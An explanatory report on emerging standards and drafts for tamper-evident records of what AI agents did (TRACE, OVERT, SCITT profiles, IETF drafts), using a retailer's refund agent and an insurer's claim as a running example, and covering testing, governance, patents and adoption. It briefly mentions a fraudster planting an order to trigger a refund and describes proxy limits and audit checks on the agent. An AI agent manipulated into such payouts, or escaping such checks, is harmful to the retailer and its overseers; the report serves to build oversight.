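| SCITT profiles (Emirdag, Toraman) | Who registered which record | An operator that edits records later | Operator and transparency service | Gaps in numbers or a broken chain | A security module for keys in Emirdag's draft | Not a condition for posting a draft | Not a condition for posting a draft |
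| Compact decisions (Farley, Chueayen) | Which verdict the operator signed | Anyone without the operator's key | Operator | Comparison with outside lists | None | Not a condition for posting a draft | Not a condition for posting a draft |
| VAP | That each logged attempt has an outcome | An operator that edits records after anchoring them | Operator | Totals that don't balance | None | Not a condition for posting a draft | Not a condition for posting a draft |
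| Microsoft's AGT | What the toolkit decided | Intruders who can't rebuild the hash chain | Operator | A broken hash chain | Only at the Advanced level | Microsoft's toolkit | Yes, run by the operator |

For the $480 claim, a SCITT profile with the amount and limit in plain text is probably enough, and it needs no special hardware. An insurer that covers a million refunds a year could ask for TRACE evidence from a rented machine, with each record registered the same day. OVERT at AAL-4 makes more sense for an insurer that would rather rely on a human assessor than a chip.

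The retailer can also combine an OVERT record with an AMD attestation report. Vaara has an experimental feature that computes a 64-byte hash of the record and places it in the report's 64-byte field. The insurer then checks the record's signature and the chip's signature separately. This requires a new attestation report for every refund, so a busy system would do better with a signing key created inside the TEE.

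### What conformance testing needs

A company can claim to follow any of these formats, and the claim is worth little until somebody tests it. The cheapest test uses *shared test vectors*, which are sample files published with the correct answers. A vector for the refund would contain the record, its exact bytes, the hash, the public key, the signature and the result that every verifier must reach. Damaged files are the more valuable ones:

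| Test file | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The genuine refund record | Valid |
| The same record with the limit changed from $400 to $500 | Invalid signature |
| A signed record that gives the limit twice | Invalid record |
| A genuine record with a log receipt from an unknown service | Valid signature, registration unproven |
| A genuine record with the limit withheld | No evidence about the limit |
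| A month's log without its last ten records | Incomplete, if the closing statement gives the full count |

Test vectors catch only the errors that someone anticipated, so a format also needs a second, independent implementation. Two programs that write records and two that verify them give four combinations to test. A vendor that tests its own writer with its own verifier covers only one, and both programs may contain the same mistake. Testing all four would quickly expose problems like the two readings of Cardillo's signature rule or the undefined hash encoding in Emirdag's draft.

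OVERT comes closest to having two implementations, but they can't yet verify each other's records if one writes CBOR and the other signs JSON. Vaara's verifier does not depend on its record-writing code, so developers of another CBOR implementation could test their records against it. GLACIS writes that the standard requires conformance test suites for protocol profiles. Developers can use TRACE's schema to check that a record has the right fields, but not that a signature is genuine or that a measurement belongs to a reviewed program.

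Microsoft has the clearest procedure for claiming conformance. A company runs the test suite for its chosen level, confirms that every test passes, and links to the results. If the code is proprietary, the company may instead show the results to the toolkit's maintainers under a confidentiality agreement, but the insurer then has to take the maintainers' word for them. A test suite also carries over any faults in its specification. In version 1.0, for example, AGT's audit hash leaves out the approver's name.

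An independent assessor is needed to check the retailer's installation, because even a perfect test of the software would not show whether a payment key is in use outside the proxy. Of these proposals, only OVERT has a planned programme of qualified assessors, and GLACIS requires them to be structurally independent of the operator they assess. For the refund agent, an assessor could request a refund of exactly $500, which the proxy should allow, and one of $500.01, which it should refuse. The assessor would then look for both records in the log, search the retailer's systems for other copies of the payment key, and repeat these checks after any change to the proxy.

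## Get the standard adopted

The retailer has little reason to keep signed records when no insurer asks for them, and insurers have little reason to ask because hardly any retailer could supply them. Adopting a format early is also risky, because one vendor may end up controlling it, a rival format may win, or the other side's lawyers may use the records in court. Earlier standards for signed evidence faced similar problems, and for most of them, few people ever checked the signatures.

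### Who controls TRACE?

On 25 August 2026, OPAQUE contributed TRACE to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts projects for competing companies. In its original announcement, the foundation promised vendor-neutral governance and named the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, as host of the technical work. Poireault reported this, then corrected the article after learning that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of CoSAI from their statements. The correction doesn't include a reason for the removal.

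Perhaps somebody announced an agreement too early. But the change leaves open who controls the project in practice. A foundation can own a project's name while engineers from one company decide which changes to accept. Those engineers might decide, for example, whether a competitor's chip counts as a trusted platform. Before requiring TRACE records, the insurer should find out who sits on the technical committee and whether the other members can outvote OPAQUE. Linux Foundation projects normally have a written charter that sets these rules, and a limit on seats per company would be a good sign.

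A neutral committee could still favor one approach. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and TII developed TRACE, and AMD and Intel make processors that it relies on. None of them has much reason to point out that a cheap outside log would be enough for a $480 claim.

### OVERT's patents and covenant

GLACIS has filed three US provisional patent applications on methods described in OVERT. The applications claim combinations of methods, not individual tools such as SHA-256 or Merkle trees.

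| Filed | Subjects include | Where the refund agent might come close |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Attestation that leaves content with the operator, controlled sampling, and signals for pricing insurance risk | The insurer sets its premium from the retailer's records |
| 19 March 2026 | Tracing the causes of drift, and authorising agents to start other agents | The refund agent starts a helper |
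| 19 March 2026 | Chains of attestations between organisations, and records tied to a session and to consent | The retailer passes the refund to its payments contractor |

GLACIS also makes an irrevocable promise, or *covenant*, not to assert these patents against anyone whose implementation conforms to OVERT. The covenant is royalty-free, covers commercial products and binds any later owner of the patents. According to Standards Law's *Non-Asserts, Pledges, and Covenants*, such promises were first made by individual companies outside any standards body, and some bodies, including OASIS, now offer them as an option in their patent rules.

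Implementations outside the standard get no such protection. GLACIS advises their developers to do their own "freedom-to-operate analysis", in which a lawyer checks whether a product would infringe anyone's patents. It describes its patents as a way to prevent unlicensed use of its methods outside OVERT. A retailer that uses a registered OVERT profile is protected from GLACIS's patent claims, but one that uses the same combination of methods in a simpler format of its own might not be. It is less clear whether a retailer is protected if it tries to conform but fails one requirement because of a bug.

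The covenant also weakens the usual protection against a bad steward. If the owner of an open format neglects it or favours its own products, users can normally copy the text and continue without the owner. A group that did this with OVERT would lose the covenant unless its version counted as coming from a "successor registry maintainer".

The risk is smaller than it looks from the list of filings. Adopters can infringe a granted patent but not an application, and examiners may reject or narrow these claims because much of the underlying technology is decades old. A US provisional application lapses after 12 months unless the applicant files a full one. The first of the three reached that deadline on 13 November 2026, so an adopter should ask GLACIS which filings are still pending. For companies that follow the standard, the covenant is better than paying the "reasonable" licence fees that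 some standards bodies allow. GLACIS could remove most of the remaining doubt by extending the covenant to anyone who reads or writes the record format, even if the rest of their system doesn't conform.

Patents also affect the IETF drafts. Joel David Hillier filed a disclosure with the IETF listing a patent application that covers one section of Hillier's own draft, *AI Governance Verified*. The IETF requires contributors to disclose patents they know of, but it doesn't require free licences. A retailer should search these disclosures before adopting any draft.

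### Vendors who write the standard and sell the tools

GLACIS has a reasonable case for writing OVERT itself. *OVERT 1.0* makes the usual argument against closed formats and adds that GLACIS would rather win customers with a better product than by locking rivals out. Vendors also have customers waiting and engineers to do the work. Certificate Transparency, one of the most successful transparency systems in use, came from Google, which made a browser and ran some of the logs.

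The case against a vendor-written standard is that the vendor can shape it around its own product. GLACIS keeps its enforcement engine and notary off public repositories and shows the source code only under a confidentiality agreement. It calls the engine its "commercial core" and fears that a rival would copy it. Regulated customers can inspect the code, but an insurer's expert who finds a flaw may not be free to warn other insurers. GLACIS also maintains the reference tools for verification, according to its *OVERT 1.1* (2026). If those tools differ from the text of the standard, developers may well follow the tools.

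Who decides what conforms to a standard matters more than who wrote it. A competitor should be able to build an implementation, test it and have it certified without permission from the vendor that wrote the standard. GLACIS states in its patent policy that "no single commercial entity has unilateral control" over profile registration, conformance criteria or certification. An insurer can check this claim by asking for the names and employers of the people who make those decisions.

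Working through a standards body is a more established route to adoption. IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) argues that a standard written by many parties usually spreads much further than one vendor's work. But this route is slower, and in 2026 the IETF had far more proposals than groups to handle them.

### At least 17 drafts for one kind of evidence

A count of drafts posted to the IETF shows the extent of the overlap. It includes every draft that defines records or signed evidence of what an AI system did, decided or had permission to do. It leaves out general building blocks such as SCITT and RATS, and formats from outside the IETF such as OVERT and TRACE. *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026), one of the drafts not yet described here, deals with claims about an agent's authority and identity. The total is a minimum because anyone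 can post another draft at any time.

| What the draft would cover in the refund | Drafts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's authority | Bu, Munoz | 2 |
| The limit check's verdict | Chueayen, Farley | 2 |
| The action and its outcome | Emirdag, Gomes Marques, Mih, Sirkkavaara, Toraman, and the draft on execution outcomes | 6 |
| The whole conversation or run | Birkholz and colleagues, Cardillo | 2 |
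| The model behind the output | Sharif, SPICE-INFERENCE-CHAIN | 2 |
| Links between several companies' records | Kühlewind and Birkholz | 1 |
| Governance in general | Hillier, VAP | 2 |

*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that new groups and specifications on AI seem to appear almost weekly, but finds less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect. That finding fits the differences between the table's rows, since a record of the agent's authority and a record of the model cover different information, but it doesn't fit the third row, where six drafts offer ways to record the same $480 refund. Translating each of those six formats directly into every other would take 30 converters (6 × 5), while translating through one common format would take 12.

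Work is also under way outside the IETF. MITRE's draft *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (Spina et al., 2026) went from a first threat model in January to public review in March. Companies also have to choose among the protocols that connect agents, a problem Branscombe (2026) discusses in *The protocol proliferation problem*.

The retailer can start before one format becomes standard, because an outside timestamp or log receipt can cover the hash of any file and stays valid if the retailer later changes format. The retailer should avoid building anything that depends on features unique to one draft. Insurers could do more to reduce the number of formats, since a few large insurers that agreed on a common core would settle the choice faster than a committee.

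### The IETF tries to form a group

The IETF began with a side meeting on agent communication in Montreal in November 2025, which drew 125 people to the room and about as many online. A session in March 2026, described in Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026), tried to coordinate the various initiatives, including work at the W3C and the Linux Foundation. Then on 23 July, in Vienna, the IETF held a session to decide whether to form a working group called agentproto. On 2 July, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* had still described it as "not chartered yet". Six of the eight results in IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) matter here:

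| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the proposed scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

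About three-quarters of those with an opinion rejected the scope, but a similar share wanted a group with the charter that contained it. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the note-takers, warned against reading "is it correct" as "is it complete". The discussion still points to real disagreement. The proposers wanted both a new session protocol and a framework to connect it with other work. Stephen Farrell suggested dropping the framework and waiting until somebody had shown that agents could pass authorisation data safely. Brian Trammell wanted the smallest set of building blocks that would work.

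The last two rows are the most informative for anyone choosing a standard. More than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as offered to implement the result. Santosh Pallagatti asked why users of MCP and A2A, which already work at scale, would move to something new.

A few speakers raised questions an insurer would ask. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that sessions end and credentials expire, and that an audit is worth building only if it can identify who was responsible for an agent. The refund agent's token expired at 11:00 on the day of the refund, so for the record to be useful months later, it has to name the retailer as well as the token. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the framework would show who is legally liable for an agent, and mentioned that the American Bar Association was interested.

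The show of hands wasn't binding, and the meeting ended with plans for a new mailing list and a revised charter, but no working group. In their request for the session, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*, the organisers said they expected to coordinate with outside projects through people who belong to both. That arrangement could break down if those people change jobs.

The IETF gave auditing its own session in San Francisco in November, after declining the request in July. The agenda covered the difference between logging and auditing, three use cases and a draft charter, and excluded presentations of proposed solutions. It listed agentproto, SCITT and RATS as related work. A session like this can only test support, and the IETF's leadership has to approve a charter before a working group exists. For now, a retailer should not plan on an IETF standard for these records within a year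 or two.

### Drafts that AI helped to write

Drafts have also become much easier to produce. In February 2026, participants on the IETF's general mailing list debated AI "slop", the subject line's term, in more than 80 messages. Bob Hinden liked the idea of requiring authors to disclose AI use. John Levine expected people who submit the worst drafts to lie, either because their English was too poor to understand the rule or because their employers paid a bonus for publishing a standard. In another reply, Orie (2026) described using "A LOT of AI" on a draft and suggested that documents list the models used to produce them. Co-chair Orie Steele used an AI agent to compile the July minutes, named the model, and asked participants for corrections.

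Disclosing AI use reveals little about a draft's quality. A draft that a model wrote and an expert checked may be better than one that a careless person typed. Reviewers have limited attention, and two working programs would be a better filter than a disclosure. A group could decline to discuss a format until its authors have shown two programs that exchange refund records and reject the same damaged files. AI makes the second program easy to write too, but different teams should still write the two, preferably with different models, because one model might misread an ambiguous rule the same way twice.

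### Who pays, and who gains?

The retailer pays for the proxy, the storage and the outside log, while its insurer, regulator and customers get much of the benefit. The records could also cost the retailer money in court. If the true limit was $400, a signed record would defeat the claim. Even an honest retailer makes mistakes, and a lawyer for dissatisfied customers could demand a year of records and search them for refunds that the agent wrongly refused. In US federal courts, the duty to preserve electronic evidence generally begins when a company should expect a lawsuit. A company that never made a record has none to preserve, so keeping fewer records can look safer.

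An insurer could make the records worthwhile for a retailer by discounting its premium. Suppose keeping the records costs the retailer $15,000 a year and makes it lose an average of $25,000 a year in disputes it would otherwise have won. If the records save the insurer $60,000 a year in false or inflated claims, any discount between $40,000 and $60,000 leaves both better off. These figures are invented, and no insurer seems to have published real ones. Retailers with sound controls would probably accept the discount first, and the insurer could then reasonably ask why the others had refused.

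The US card networks used a similar method to get chip technology adopted. Starting in October 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card usually fell on whichever side, the bank or the shop, had not adopted it. No law forced shops to buy new terminals. By March 2019, according to Visa, counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded was down 87% from September 2015. An insurance policy could likewise pay a claim in full if the retailer has a valid refund record from the day, and pay half if it doesn't.

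So far, insurers have mainly tried to limit their exposure to AI risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. But when a retailer has to buy AI cover separately, the underwriter will ask about its controls, and that is the natural time for the underwriter to ask for records too.

Confidentiality could reduce the legal risk of reporting some events. Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) describes SAFE, a proposal to collect AI incidents and near misses confidentially, notify the people affected and turn repeated failures into security controls. Similarly, US pilots have long reported their errors to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the report arrives within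 ten days. The retailer might share attempted $900 refunds on such terms. Confidentiality wouldn't work for the disputed $480 refund, because its record is useless unless the insurer can see it.

### Law and procurement as counterweights

Legislators could make the records compulsory, but few have come close. The AI Act's logging duties probably don't cover the refund agent and don't demand tamper-evidence. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, a court can presume that a company's product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence the court has ordered it to produce. The directive includes software, but it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data. It therefore gives a maker of medical software more reason to keep good records than it gives the retailer, whose loss on a false refund isn't covered.

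Verifiable records also have a small advantage in court. Since December 2017, US federal rules have let a party authenticate a copied file with a written certification, typically based on matching hashes, instead of calling a witness. In the EU, courts presume that a timestamp from an officially approved provider has the correct date and that the data is unaltered. These rules can save a party an expert's fee, which may be more than the value of a single refund.

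Procurement is quicker than legislation because one large buyer can act alone. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation, whose members include OpenAI and Siemens, to write specifications for assessing AI products. At the launch, it said that business partners "require evidence of trustworthy AI in contracts and vendor evaluations". This is a sponsor's description of the market, and "evidence" could mean a completed questionnaire. A useful contract clause would be much more specific. For the refund agent, it would name the format and its exact revision, the tools that need a record every time they are used, the outside log, and the deadline for handing records over. It should also set a consequence for missing records, because a vendor could otherwise easily neglect to keep them.

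### What happened to earlier standards

The fate of earlier schemes for signed evidence depended largely on whether anyone had to supply it and whether anyone checked it.

| Standard | Who had to supply the evidence? | Who checked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Certification authorities | Browsers, automatically |
| PGP signatures on PyPI | Nobody | Almost nobody |
| PyPI's newer signed statements | Nobody, but common publishing software adds them | PyPI at upload, and few downloaders |
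| npm provenance | Nobody | Users who run an extra command |
| C2PA content credentials | Nobody at first | Few of the platforms that show the pictures |

Certificate Transparency is the clear success. Google's engineers proposed it after attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority, in 2011 and issued false certificates, including one for Google. In 2015, its logs helped Google discover that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. Symantec's own searches then found 164 more for 76 domains, along with 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. Chrome extended the rule to every authority for certificates issued after 30 April 2018, Apple followed that October, and Firefox did so in 2025. An authority that refused would have been selling certificates that triggered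 browser warnings on its customers' websites.

A few browser makers built the check into software that people already used, so nobody had to persuade millions of web users to inspect a log. The penalty for a missing proof was immediate. An insurer who examines a refund record months later has no comparable power over the retailer when the refund is made.

PyPI's older signatures show what happens without any of this. For years, Python developers could upload a PGP signature with each package, but pip, the standard installer, never checked it. Because PyPI displayed the signatures, some users may have assumed somebody was checking them. In May 2023, PyPI reviewed the previous three years and found about 50,000 signatures from 1,069 keys. Outsiders could meaningfully verify only 36% of the keys. Even if those verifiable keys had made all 50,000 signatures, the signatures would have covered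 just 0.3% of the files uploaded in that time. PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures that May.

The newer statements, introduced in November 2024, spread much faster because the usual publishing workflow on GitHub creates them automatically. By PyPI's count, they accompanied about 17% of uploads in 2025. Automation solved most of the problem of supplying evidence but did little to increase demand for it. PyPI checks each statement when it arrives, but pip did not check them by default when they were introduced.

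The JavaScript package registry npm had the same experience. It opened its provenance feature for testing in April 2023, and by September about 3,800 projects had adopted it, out of more than two million packages. People had downloaded versions with provenance more than 500 million times, but npm's ordinary install command did not verify provenance. The download count therefore measures how popular the packages were, not how many people checked where they came from.

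C2PA content credentials are signed information about where a picture or video came from and how it was edited. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the group behind them in 2021, and camera and phone makers have since built them into products. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with these credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it wasn't real, in the video's description. Building credentials into products had not ensured that viewers would see them. In response, a California law passed in 2025 requires large platforms to detect such data and show it to users from January 2027.

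For runtime records, the California approach may work better than a duty on retailers alone. A regulator could require insurers that rely on a retailer's controls to verify a sample of its records every quarter. Both sides would then find missing keys and broken files long before a dispute, while they could still fix them.

### What nearly 135,000 downloads show

The Linux Foundation's main evidence of interest in TRACE is that its Python library "recorded nearly 135,000 PyPI downloads within 10 weeks" of its launch in June, or about 1,900 a day. PyPI counts file downloads, including automated ones, so this figure doesn't show how many people use the library. Many software projects reinstall all their libraries each time someone changes the code, and they do it for several versions of Python. A project that runs its tests 50 times a day on four versions can produce 200 downloads a day. Ten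 such projects would produce 140,000 in ten weeks, even if no insurer received a signed record. Mirrors and security scanners also download new packages, and any popular program that depends on the library adds more downloads.

PyPI doesn't display download counts on its own site, partly because its maintainers consider them inaccurate and not very useful. *TRACE v0.1* (2026) is still a preview, so most of the serious users were probably experimenting. The download count does show that some developers' systems fetch the library regularly, and many of the IETF drafts have no comparable evidence.

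Better measures would be how many unrelated operators register records, how many records someone other than the operator has verified, and how many contracts require them. The number of contracts is the most important, and there seem to be no public examples. No insurer, regulator or court appears to require TRACE or OVERT records either. Microsoft's highest conformance level calls for TRACE, but Microsoft supplies the toolkit and doesn't have to decide whether to believe a retailer's refund record.

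### Could payment networks be first?

Payment companies come closest, having started to use signed evidence about agents. In September 2025, Google and more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and American Express, announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). AP2 uses *mandates*, which are signed statements of what a customer has authorised. One kind sets conditions in advance, such as "a camera for under $600". Another records the customer's approval of an exact shopping basket and price. If the customer later denies the purchase, the shop can show the mandate.

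In October 2025, Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which a shopping agent signs its requests so that a shop can tell it from a malicious bot. The protocol builds on Web Bot Auth, which Flanagan describes as IETF work on cryptographic authentication for automated visitors to websites.

These schemes address a different question from the insurer's. A mandate proves what a customer allowed an agent to buy, but here the retailer is paying a refund to the customer. The refund limit is the retailer's internal rule, so no customer would sign it. AP2's mandates would still have helped if the retailer had accepted only orders with a signed mandate. The fraudster's planted camera order would have lacked one, and the proxy could have refused the refund.

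Card networks can also get companies to keep evidence. Under rules Visa introduced in 2023, a shop can defeat certain false fraud claims by showing two earlier, undisputed purchases by the same customer with matching details, such as the device and the delivery address. Visa specified which details count, and shops that keep them win disputes they used to lose. The data don't need signatures, because the card company already has its own record of the earlier purchases.

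A payment company could apply both ideas to refunds. It could refuse any refund from an agent unless the request included the hash of a signed record, then check within the hour that an outside log had registered the record. It wouldn't need to read the retailer's policy or see the customer's messages. A missing record would stop the next refund, much as a missing log proof stops a web page from loading. But the retailer usually bears the loss from a false refund, so the payment company has little reason to build this. The first requirement is more likely to appear in purchases by agents, because banks and card networks bear part of the losses from fraud there.
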